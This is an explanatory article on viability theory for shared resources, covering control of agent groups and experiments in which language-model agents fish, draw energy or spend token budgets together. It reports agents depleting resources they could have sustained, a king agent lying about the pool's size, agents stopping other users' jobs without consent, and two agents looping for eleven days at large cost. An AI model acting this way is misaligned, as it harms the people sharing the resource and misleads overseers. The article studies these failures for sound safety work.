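One can describe a very large group by a probability distribution, which gives the share of agents in each region of the state space, instead of tracking each agent. Cavagnari, Marigonda and Quincampoix define viability for such distributions in *Compatibility of State Constraints and Dynamics for Multiagent Control Systems*.

An agent at x can move at any velocity in a set F(μ, x). This set may depend on the whole distribution μ, because agents can affect one another. A planner chooses a velocity v(x) for the agents at each point, and the distribution changes according to

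∂μ/∂t + div(vμ) = 0

Under this equation, agents move but never appear or disappear. The constraint set K is now a set of distributions. For example, K could contain every distribution in which at most a tenth of the agents have a reserve below 4 units. K is viable if, for every starting distribution in K, some choice of velocities keeps the distribution in K forever. It is invariant if every choice does.

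To test this, Cavagnari and colleagues measure how far apart two distributions are by the root-mean-square distance that agents would have to move to turn one into the other, using the most efficient matching. Let d(μ) be the distance from μ to K, and let p be its gradient. K is viable if and only if

inf over v of ∫ v(x) · p(x) dμ(x) ≤ (L + 1) d(μ)

where L limits how quickly the available velocities change with the agent's state and the distribution. The left side is the slowest rate at which the planner can make the distance grow. If that rate is at most proportional to the distance, a group that starts at distance zero can stay there. The condition plays the same role as Nagumo's. Since d does not have a gradient everywhere, the theorem states it in the weaker sense used for the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. For invariance, the fastest rate of growth replaces the slowest.

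A finite group is also a distribution, with an equal share of the total at each agent's state. But a finite group may be unable to stay in a viable set of distributions. The planner can divide an infinite group in any proportion, while five agents can only be divided into fifths. Five agents can therefore never meet a limit that requires exactly half of them to be on each side of a line, even though an infinite group may be able to.

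Cavagnari and colleagues use an earlier result that helps to compare large groups. If two distributions start a distance ε apart, then for any path of the first, the second has a path that stays within

ε · exp(LT + Te^(LT))

of it up to time T. As a group grows, it can usually start closer to a given distribution, so ε shrinks. But the bound loosens very fast. With L = 1, the factor multiplying ε is about 41 at T = 1 and 19 million at T = 2. The nearby path may also divide the group in proportions that a finite number of agents cannot match. At best, the result suggests that a large group can stay close to a viable path for a short time. A claim that the group will stay within its limits would need a safety margin and a separate argument for finite groups.

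Using distributions does not remove the curse of dimensionality either. To store a distribution on a computer, one has to simplify it, for example by recording the share of agents at each of ten levels to the nearest percentage point. There are about 4.3 trillion such distributions, the same as the number of ways to place a hundred identical agents on ten levels.

### What can be certified today

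An operator can certify a stock of any practical size, shared by any number of agents, if the agents affect it only through their total use, its growth is known, and software caps what each agent takes. The agents can differ, and some can be uncooperative. This may be the most useful case for language-model agents, because enforced caps let the operator leave their instructions and notes out of the state, where they would otherwise add thousands of variables.

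When each agent's private state matters too, certification is practical if the dynamics and limits are linear, if the agents are identical and have few possible levels, or if enforced quotas split the problem into small ones. For nonlinear systems without such structure, certified calculations currently handle about five state variables. No practical method can yet certify a large group of different agents with nonlinear private dynamics and a joint limit. Learned filters can reduce failures in such groups, but an operator has to rely on the filters' measured safety rates.

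## What does a certificate guarantee when the model is wrong or uncertain?

A viability certificate guarantees that the limits hold if the resource behaves as the model assumes, the agents' actions stay within the assumed bounds, the measurements are as accurate as assumed, and the system starts in the certified set. If any of these conditions fails, the system may still be safe, but the certificate no longer gives a reason to think so.

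An operator can protect a certificate by assuming less, for example that the fish stock grows by at least 80 per cent a round rather than exactly doubling. The weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but fewer states are safe under it.

### Errors in the dynamics

Suppose that the fish left in the five-agent lake multiply by g each round instead of doubling. If the agents take 20 units a round, the stock repeats itself when x = g(x − 20), which gives

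x = 20g/(g − 1)

| Growth factor g | Smallest viable stock | Largest harvest a full lake can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 50 |
| 1.8 | 45 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 33.3 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 20 |
| Below 1.25 | None | Less than the agents need |

An operator who believes that g is 2 would certify a stock of 45. If g is really 1.5, the stock falls to 37.5, 26.3 and 9.4, and in the fourth round the agents cannot meet their needs. An error in g matters more when growth is slow. If the true g is 10 per cent below the estimate, the smallest viable stock is 5 units higher than calculated when the estimate is 2, but about 17 units higher when it is 1.5.

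If the operator knows only that g lies between 1.5 and 2, it can treat g as a disturbance, as the Lake Bourget committee treated its members' disagreements. Slower growth never helps, so the guaranteed viability kernel is [60, 100], the kernel for g = 1.5, even if g changes from round to round.

The operator can also check the assumption while the system runs, but may find the error too late. Suppose the certificate assumes that g is at least 1.8. The agents leave 30 units in the water and find 48 the next round, so g was only 1.6. At that rate they need a stock of at least 53.3, so a stock of 48 can't be sustained unless growth recovers.

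Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2017), in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, measured how much of a kernel such caution removes. They modelled a dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia, where fumigation can raise the daily death rate of mosquitoes from 3.3 to 5 per cent. The share of people infected had to stay at or below 0.001 per cent for 60 days. They computed the kernel with transmission rates fitted to the 2013 outbreak, then with a range for each rate, and then with ranges twice as wide. Many of the states in the first kernel were missing from the second, and the third was smaller still.

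The ranges were very wide, however. Even the narrower ones extended to about 65 and 350 times the fitted rates, which may be why the kernels were small. Faster transmission never helps in Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara's model, so the worst case is rates that stay at the top of their ranges. Narrower ranges would therefore enlarge the kernel more than a ban on sudden swings would, although Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara attribute part of the loss to scenarios in which the rates swing between extremes from day to day.

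### Errors in measurement

If each reading of the stock can be wrong by up to 5 units, a reading of 45 or more guarantees a true stock of at least 40. The agents can then take up to the reading minus 25 and still leave the 20 units that the lake needs. The next reading might be as low as 35, which looks like a doomed state, so the agents need to remember what earlier readings ruled out. They know from the previous round that the stock is at least 40, so they can safely take 4 units each.

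A margin that is large enough for a reading may be too small for a prediction. Suppose the reading is 50, so the true stock is between 45 and 55. The agents take 25 units, and the next reading fails to arrive. The remaining fish double, so the agents' best estimate is again 50, but the error doubles too, and the true stock could be between 40 and 60. If they subtract the usual margin of 5 and take 25 again, they could leave only 15 units, which grow to 30.

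*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) identifies the same problem in robots that estimate their position from noisy sensors. A filter that treats the estimate as exact may not act until failure is unavoidable, and the estimation error changes as the robot moves. The paper's method adds the estimate and its uncertainty to the state. It then solves the Hamilton–Jacobi problem against an opponent that chooses how the sensor readings differ from their predicted values, within bounds that depend on the current uncertainty. In simulations, the resulting filters nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when filters treated the estimate as exact. They were also less cautious than equally safe filters that used padding.

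This approach adds many state variables. Describing the uncertainty in n quantities takes n(n + 1)/2 of them, or 15 for five quantities. Paudel and Borquez therefore approximate the solution with a neural network, whose errors can affect safety. Their theoretical guarantee applies to each moment separately, so it does not establish that a whole journey is safe with the stated probability.

Barrier functions need similar protection. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes two common approaches. One tests the barrier inequality at the estimated state and adds a margin, but it tends to allow collisions as the estimation error grows. The other requires a single action that is safe for every state the robot might be in. A robot that doesn't know which side of an obstacle it is on may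 have no such action except to stop.

Rober and colleagues take the worst case only for the part of the inequality that does not depend on the action. After choosing an action, their program checks whether the part it ignored could matter. If it could not, the action satisfies the true barrier inequality. They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter with less caution. The network has no guarantee, but it steered a four-legged robot through obstacles where the robot had hit one under a standard filter because of errors in its position estimate.

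Shared stocks are easier in this respect because taking less is safer whatever the true stock is, so the agents never have to choose a side. In the continuous-time lake, a unit of harvest also reduces the stock by one unit at every stock level, so the part that Rober and colleagues ignore is zero and their check always succeeds.

### Chance and long horizons

Worst-case bounds take no account of how likely the worst case is. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define a kernel that does. The *stochastic viability kernel* at confidence level β contains the starting states from which some policy satisfies

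P(x(t) is in K for t = 0, 1, …, T) ≥ β

To compute it, let V(t, x) be the highest achievable probability of staying within the limits from round t to round T. At the final round, V is 1 inside the constraint set and 0 outside. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

V(t, x) = max over u of E[V(t + 1, f(x, u, w))] for x in K, and 0 otherwise

Here w is the random shock, and E is the average over its possible values. The kernel consists of the states where V(0, x) ≥ β. The calculation assumes that shocks in different rounds are independent and follow the same distribution. If there are finitely many possible sequences of shocks and each has a positive probability, the kernel for β = 1 is the guaranteed viability kernel.

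Suppose that the fish in the lake usually double, but that in 1 per cent of rounds they multiply by only 1.5. If the agents always take 20 units, the chances of never breaking a limit are:

| Starting stock | Probability of staying within the limits forever |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 41 | 97.0% |
| 45 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 99.99% |
| 60 or more | 100% |

A guaranteed kernel would include only stocks of 60 and above, so it would exclude both 50 and 41 without showing that their risks differ. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) makes the general point that infinite-horizon guarantees do not capture such differences.

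The agents in this example can promise to stay within the limits forever because a single good round usually takes them closer to stocks where bad rounds no longer threaten them. In other systems, the risk never goes away. Doyen and De Lara give the example of a state that must stay at −1, 0 or 1. The controller has to move it one step up or down each round, and a shock can add another step, with a 1 per cent chance in each direction. Whenever the state is 0, a shock in the same direction as the move breaks the limit. Starting from 0, the state has about an 82 per cent chance of staying within the limits for 40 rounds. The paper reports 67 per cent because its recursion leaves the state at 0 after a round without a shock, instead of moving it to 1 or −1.

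If the risk of leaving the safe set is at most δ in each round, the chance of staying inside it for H rounds is at least (1 − δ)^H, as Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) show in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*. With a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per round, that chance is 98.8 per cent for 12 rounds but only about 37 per cent for 1,000, and it approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A 95 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 rounds requires a risk of about 1 in 19,500 per round. Mestres and colleagues also note that if shocks can be arbitrarily large, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability one. An operator should therefore state how many rounds a safety probability covers.

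Small risks are also hard to establish. If the operator knows only the mean and variance of the next safety margin, the method of Mestres and colleagues requires the mean to be about 32 standard deviations above the required level to keep the risk to at most 0.1 per cent. If the operator also knew that the margin followed a normal distribution, about 3.1 standard deviations would be enough. Sample data can replace knowledge of the mean and variance, but the result then holds only with high confidence because the sample may be unrepresentative.

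### Learning viability from experience

An operator without a reliable model can try to learn which actions are viable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines the safety of a state as the quantity of viable actions there. In the lake, this quantity is x − 40, the width of the range in the regulation map.

Their learner tries an action and observes the next state. If the system fails, the learner assigns that state-action pair a value of zero. Otherwise, it assigns the pair its current estimate of the next state's safety. Zeros therefore spread backwards from failures, much as deletions spread in the viability algorithm. In the lake, the learner first finds that a stock of 20 leads to collapse, then that 30 leads to 20, then that 35 leads to 30. A learner trained only on successful fishing could not locate the edge of the kernel.

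Heim and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions, the values of all non-viable state-action combinations converge to zero if the learner samples every combination at random infinitely often. Their practical version, which uses a statistical model to avoid actions that look dangerous, lacks this guarantee. They tested it on a simulated hovering spaceship and a simulated running robot, each with one state variable and one action. In both tests about 8 per cent of the samples ended in failure, or about 20 failures for the spaceship and 40 for the runner. Heim and colleagues recommend the method where failures are undesirable but not critical. It could therefore be used on a simulated fishery, but not on a real one, where 40 collapses would be unacceptable.

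Another approach is to penalise failure and let an ordinary learning algorithm find the best-scoring policy. The proof by Massiani and colleagues that a finite penalty is enough relies on an upper bound, T, on how long a doomed system can last. The penalty in their formula contains the factor

1/γ^T

where γ is the weight on a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. In the lake with whole units, a doomed stock runs out within five rounds, so for γ = 0.5 the factor is 32. If the stock is measured in thousandths of a unit, the longest delay is 15 rounds and the factor is about 33,000. With a continuous stock there is no bound, because stocks just below 40 can last as long as one likes, and the theorem does not apply.

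The theorem covers deterministic systems in which no failure is acceptable. Penalties work less well when the operator tolerates some risk. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait safely or take a reward that leads to failure, and the best policy within the permitted risk takes the reward 10 per cent of the time. The agent always takes the reward if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of waiting and taking the reward scores the same. The paper does not establish whether a finite penalty still ensures safety when a neural network represents the values.

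Massiani and colleagues (2025) study a score that also includes a bonus for varied behaviour, measured by entropy. In a round with n viable actions, a safe policy can earn a bonus of at most ln n. In the lake with whole units, 21 total harvests are viable at a stock of 60 but only one at 40, so the bonus draws the agents away from the edge. With a large enough penalty, always choosing the policy's most likely action is safe.

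The paper supports its robustness claim with experiments, not a proof. Massiani and colleagues trained simulated pendulums and hopping robots without noise, then added random errors to their actions. Policies trained with a larger bonus avoided failure at higher noise levels, but the hopping robots also moved more slowly or, in some cases, learned to stand still. If the bonus grows while the penalty stays fixed, the bonus eventually outweighs the penalty and makes failure more likely.

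### What can an operator assume about a language-model agent?

A certificate for a group of agents needs bounds on their actions. An engineer can find a pump's maximum flow in its specification, but a language-model agent has no comparable specification. A new prompt, a model update or a message from another agent can change how much it consumes.

Instructions are not a reliable bound. *Agent Contracts* cites research in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets set in their prompts. It also describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, running up a $47,000 bill.

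An operator could instead estimate from tests how often agents take too much, and compute a stochastic viability kernel. But the error rates measured in tests must still hold in use, and the usual calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose each of the five agents has a 1 per cent chance of taking 10 units instead of 4 in any round. If their errors are independent, all five take 10 in one round in 10 billion. If they run the same model and a shared message triggers the error, all five could take 10 in one round in a hundred. A bad update can also cause errors for many rounds, and an attacker can trigger an error when it would do the most harm.

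It is safer to assume that an agent may do anything the platform permits. The agent is then treated as a bounded disturbance, and the certificate depends on the software that enforces the bound, not on the model or the prompt, as with enforced quotas. The guarantee is lost if the agent can do more than the assumed bound allows, as in the split systems of Kaynama and Oishi.

The platform also has to act before the agent uses the resource. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, reserves the maximum permitted usage before it sends a request to a model. Afterwards it records the actual usage, or the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. If the accounting fails after an action has affected the outside world, the system cannot undo the effect.

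Even an enforced cap rests on assumptions. Khan sets out what a token cap depends on:

| Assumption | Support | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can copy a budget or spend it twice | The compiler rejects programs that try | A fault in the compiler |
| The estimate of a call's cost is not too low | Tests for each provider | The provider changes how it counts tokens |
| The provider respects the limit on output | Tests | Reasoning models use hidden tokens |
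| The provider reports usage correctly | Trust | Wrong or missing reports |

The first assumption matters most when agents delegate work. In Khan's tests, an unprotected program that let sub-agents draw on one budget at the same time overspent in all 30 runs, while three properly protected versions never overspent. An operator can test these assumptions more easily than the full range of a model's behaviour, because they concern a few pieces of software and a provider's billing.

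### The cost in operating room

Caution about several assumptions at once costs more than the separate margins suggest. If the fish multiply by at least g, the agents together take at most H units when the controlled ones take only what they need, and readings are accurate to within e, the smallest reading that certifies the lake is

gH/(g − 1) + e

Each uncooperative agent with a cap of 10 adds 6 units to H, which raises the bound by 12 when g is 2. Suppose there is one such agent, g is at least 1.8 and the error is at most 5 units. Taken separately, these changes raise the bound by 12, 5 and 5 units, which would bring it from 40 to 62. Together they raise it to 63.5, because the extra harvest raises the bound more when growth is slower. This leaves 61 per cent of the original range from 40 to 100. At a reading of 100, the most the five agents can safely take in a round falls from 80 units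 to 62.5.

Cautious token caps also require larger budgets. Khan's standard estimate reserves four to six times what a call actually uses. Suppose that five agents each make one call a round, all at the same time, and that the software returns unused tokens before the next round. In the last of 12 rounds, the budget must then cover reservations of 80 to 120 units, even though the agents will use only 20. This raises the smallest sufficient budget from 240 units to between 300 and 340. The operator can avoid most of this increase by counting each request's tokens exactly, but that adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call.

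An operator can recover much of the lost safe region if the platform adjusts its caps as the stock changes. With g at least 1.8 and an error of at most 5 units, the agents can safely take a total of y − 30 units when the reading is y. If the platform limits each agent to a fifth of this amount, but never to less than the 4 units it needs, the lake stays safe starting from any reading of 50 or more. This minimum reading is 13.5 units lower than with the fixed cap, and the operator doesn't have to trust any of the five agents. But the platform must take readings and update the caps every round, which a fixed cap does not require.

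## Do groups of AI agents stay within limits they could keep?

Enforced caps would be unnecessary if agents stayed within safe limits on their own. In many experiments since 2024, groups of language-model agents have depleted a shared resource that they could have sustained, though results vary widely with the model, the prompt and the rules of the game. Depletion is evidence of bad choices only if other choices could have sustained the resource, so we need to check whether this was possible in each experiment.

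### GovSim and the fisheries built on it

In GovSim, a better path always existed, because its agents need no minimum catch and can stop fishing until the lake recovers.

Piatti and colleagues tested models available in 2024 on the lake and on two other resources with the same mathematics, a pasture and a river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 7. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results lasted less than two months on average. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to agents not working out how their harvests would later affect the group. Agents sustained the resource for longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and letting them talk between harvests reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

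In another GovSim experiment, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined groups of four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. GovSim has no cap on catches, so the guaranteed viability kernel for the other four was empty, meaning they could not ensure the lake's survival from any stock level. The lake survived only when the newcomer held back. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced its catches after discussions with the group.

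Later studies gave the agents needs, so they can also fail by taking too little. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten villagers who share a lake of up to 300 fish. Each villager must eat a fixed amount every day, and the simulation ends when the fish run out or a villager starves. The prompts do not include how fast the fish stock grows. The lake can replace at most 15 fish a day in the harsh version and 45 in the rich one, so the villagers and the fish can both survive indefinitely only if the villagers' total daily needs are no higher than that limit.

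In the rich lake, groups using DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, so it was possible to survive that long. Groups using Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some groups of smaller models with altruistic starting norms fished too little and starved. In the harsh lake, survival times alone are not enough to tell whether the agents chose badly or needed more than the lake could supply.

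*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* makes the comparison easier by stating that each of its five agents needs 7 fish a round. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in 40 runs per setting. Some groups could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A run succeeded if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled a member.

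| Final capacity of the lake | Could the lake feed all five? | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes, from any stock of 70 or more | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | Only if agents saved the early surplus | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | No | 0% | 2.5% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of avoidable failure. The groups started with a full lake, well inside the kernel, and almost half of those without laws still failed. Laws appeared to help, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons.

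In the last row, the full group had no viable path through fishing alone, but a smaller group did. Four agents need 28 fish a round, exactly half of 56, so removing one agent makes the group viable only while the lake is full or the others have savings to cover the shortfall. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose preview named the member. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six that waited until round 6 or later. The numbers are small, and healthier groups may have acted sooner, but delay would also hurt a group whose viability kernel has no slack.

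A starting treasury of 100 units raised the success rate in this setting to 27.5 per cent. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by passing laws that shared out the treasury.

### Leaders, bosses and kings

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents fishing a GovSim lake choose a leader whose policy guides the harvest but doesn't bind anyone. The fish left in the water multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, so the stock never shrinks on its own and the agents can always preserve it by holding back. Even if the factor were always 1, eight agents starting with 100 units could each take 1.9 units a round for all six rounds and keep the stock above the collapse level.

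Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders lasted 129 per cent longer than leaderless groups. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, 63 per cent of those with elections survived all six rounds, while no leaderless group did. Elections may not explain all of this gain, because half the agents in the groups with elections were candidates, some of them instructed to value the group's welfare, and leaderless groups had no such agents. When a permanent leader had similar instructions, 90 per cent of groups survived, but none survived when the permanent leader was instructed to compete.

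Groups usually did worse when power was unequal. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubles after each of twelve rounds, up to its original size, and collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal game, each agent may take up to $30 a round. In a second version, one agent is a boss, with the same cap, but sees what the others take before choosing. In a third, one agent is a king, who also chooses last but has no cap. The table gives the percentage of five runs in which the pool survived, for six of the eleven models Borah tested.

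| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

All three games had a sustainable path, because the pool refills completely if the group takes half of it. But the guaranteed kernels differ. The three workers under a boss can protect the pool by themselves. If each takes $9 from a full pool and the boss takes the maximum of $30, the remaining $63 is enough for the pool to refill. The three peasants under a king cannot guarantee the pool's survival, because the king may take whatever they leave.

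GPT-5's results follow this division exactly. Most of the other models, however, also failed under a boss, even though their workers could have prevented it. GPT-4o's kings took little until the last round. When Borah also let the king lie about the size of the pool, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 60 per cent.

Behaviour can also change with the wording of a prompt. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to prompts in GovSim about how the agents regard, trust or influence one another. In groups of three, friendly statements led to clearly more sustainable harvests than hostile ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relation type. Compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, friendly statements improved results for some models and worsened them for others. An operator who measured restraint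 under one prompt therefore could not assume it under another.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026) tests more directly whether agents stop in time. Four copies of one model act as *prosumers*, households that both produce and use electricity. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, but can do without 3 of those. It can store its surplus in its own battery or add it to a shared reserve. A prosumer that stores all its surplus and doesn't cut its use needs 2.75 kWh from the reserve each night. If all four do this, they need 11 kWh.

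The reserve starts at 30 kWh and can hold K, which is 60 kWh at first. Each day a renewable source adds

rS(1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve and r is its growth rate. The reserve grows fastest when it is half full, by rK/4. Heavy use and deep discharge wear it out, which reduces K. If the prosumers ask for more than the reserve holds, each receives the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a higher cost.

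In the prompt, each agent's goal is to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that draining the reserve can reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents cannot communicate, and they do not know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

The experiment keeps demand at 11 kWh and varies only r, and with it the ratio of demand to the reserve's greatest possible growth. The main measure is the *reserve gap*, the average over all rounds of

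max(0, K/2 − S) / (K/2)

with S measured at the end of the night. A gap of zero means that the reserve never ended a night below half its capacity. The table shows the average of ten runs for each model.

| Demand ÷ greatest growth | Greatest growth (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
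| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents overdrew the reserve whenever it could not replace what they needed, and otherwise preserved it. At a ratio of 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied it, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. The same agents later paid for this, buying more than 93 per cent of their grid power in the second half of the run.

The reserve also ran down when it grew quickly and demand was proportionally higher, so slow regrowth was not the cause. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 at a ratio of 1.2 but made no significant difference to the other two models.

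#### Could the agents have sustained the reserve?

The study answers this question with two calculations that use the same reserve and available actions. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for all four prosumers to maximise the value of their combined service, counting a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as twice the loss of one given up. The other, called *open access*, searches for an approximate equilibrium among prosumers that each maximise only their own service.

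If service in the next round counts for 95 per cent as much as service now, both calculations give a reserve gap of zero at every ratio in the table. A sustaining path therefore existed, and sufficiently patient agents could have followed it out of self-interest. If the next round counts for only 90 per cent as much, open access gives gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two higher ratios, close to Grok's. The agents' draws resembled those of impatient optimisers, but the experiment cannot show whether the agents were impatient, planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve grows.

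The planner searches only policies that use fixed fractions, such as always requesting the same share of the remaining need. A single working policy is enough to show that a path existed, so this restriction does not weaken the evidence for one.

#### What a kernel would add

The reserve gap uses half capacity as its reference line, which is not the edge of a viability kernel. A reserve below that line can recover if the prosumers draw less than it grows, while even a reserve above it will eventually run out if they must keep drawing more than it can ever replace.

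The kernel depends on how much power each prosumer must receive without buying from the grid. Ignoring wear, the smallest viable reserve in kWh is:

| Power guaranteed to each prosumer per night | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kWh | 16.6 | 30 | None | None |
| 9 kWh | 9.0 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| 7 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edge of the kernel matches the reference line in only one of the twelve cases. In the first row, at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, a sustaining path existed only if the prosumers gave up some of their demand, because no policy could meet all of it forever. At 1.2, each had to do without about a twentieth of its demand, or 0.5 kWh a night (including an allowance for wear).

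A kernel would also show how long the agents have to change course. If they draw the full 11 kWh every night at a ratio of 1.2, the reserve drops below the reference line in the first round but still holds 16.8 kWh after the sixth. Up to that point, the agents can cut back to 9 kWh each and sustain that level of service indefinitely. After the seventh round, the reserve holds 13.2 kWh, and they would have to cut back further or buy from the grid.

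With wear included, the edge becomes a curve. If K were fixed at 50 kWh, for example, the last entry in the second row would rise from 15.4 to 17.8. The complete model has six state variables: the reserve, its condition and the four batteries. That is too many for an ordinary grid calculation, but if every prosumer drains its battery each night, only the reserve and its condition remain.

### Teams that waste a shared budget

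Agents can also do badly without depleting anything they were supposed to preserve. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator agent that serves every user with teams in which each agent serves a different user. The 77 scenarios covered four environments: a token budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

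In the token-budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a set of jobs overnight. In one scenario, the 92 jobs would need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million, so a limit that required every job to finish would have an empty viability kernel. The agents have to decide which jobs matter most, using what the researchers say about deadlines and consequences.

Paliskara and colleagues calculated the most valuable set of jobs that the budget allowed, so each score shows how much of an attainable result the agents achieved:

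| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team that can communicate | 30% | 12% |
| Team that cannot communicate | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Low scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

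Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. Whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice made little difference, and both versions beat the leaderless teams.

What helped in the other environments depended on why the team was failing:

- In the merge queue, teams achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible value, against more than 90 for the coordinator. With a lead, a stated order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change, they reached 97.
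- At the clinic, Opus 5 teams got an urgent patient seen in time, and rebooked the patient they displaced, in 70.5 per cent of cases. Stricter booking instructions and a rule to act on information from other callers raised this to 95.3.
- In group orders, agents often checked out before reading a message with another user's request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of them. Rerunning them unchanged rescued 46.

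These scores measure the value agents achieve, not whether they stay within limits. A team that does nothing never exceeds its token limit, but it scores zero. Under viability theory, that team would fail only if the limits also required it to finish some work, such as each user's most urgent job.

### Capacity left idle

A viability kernel does not penalise underuse either. If five agents each take 4 units a round from a full lake, they stay in the kernel forever but forgo 30 units a round. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026) that groups can underuse a resource even when every agent wants more of it and knows that more is available.

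In the experiment, 16 agents each have one job to finish within four rounds. Server B can complete two jobs a round. Server A is down for the first two rounds and can then complete up to six a round, but the status report runs two rounds late, so it still shows A as down after A recovers. Together the servers can complete 20 jobs in the four rounds, so all 16 agents could finish.

Underusing A can rule out that path. After two rounds in which B completes four jobs in total, 12 are left. The servers can complete only eight in the last round, so at least four must finish in the third, which requires at least two successful requests to A. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna made no requests to A at this point unless their instructions explained that it might recover. At most two jobs could then finish, leaving ten for the last round. The agents had not yet broken any limit, but they could no longer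 avoid missing a deadline.

In another test, nine jobs remained in the last round, and the servers could complete eight. Every agent saw a record of a successful request to A, evidence that it was working again. Nearly all agents using Claude Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or Luna then chose A, which completed six jobs while B was idle. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite split their requests between the servers but sent too many to B, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

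The agents all had the same prompt and could not see one another's choices. If nine agents each choose A with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.4, when p ≈ 0.74. To reach eight reliably, some agents must act differently from the rest, and a shared prompt gives them no basis for doing so.

Ezaki and colleagues provided such a basis by adding a number to each agent's prompt, with no instruction about how to use it:

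| Model | No number | Same number for everyone | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini spread their requests. Haiku did not use them, and Luna's behavior barely changed. When the agents also had a rule matching each number to a server, Haiku followed it and completed 7.46 jobs on average. The average was below eight because random numbers do not always divide the group in the right proportions.

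This matters for cooperative kernels because a joint policy may require identical agents to take different actions. Agents that have the same instructions and information and cannot communicate may be unable to carry out a policy that the kernel depends on.

### What a specification needs besides the region

Many of these groups started in viable states and left them, so an operator who specifies a safe region also needs a way to keep the agents inside it.

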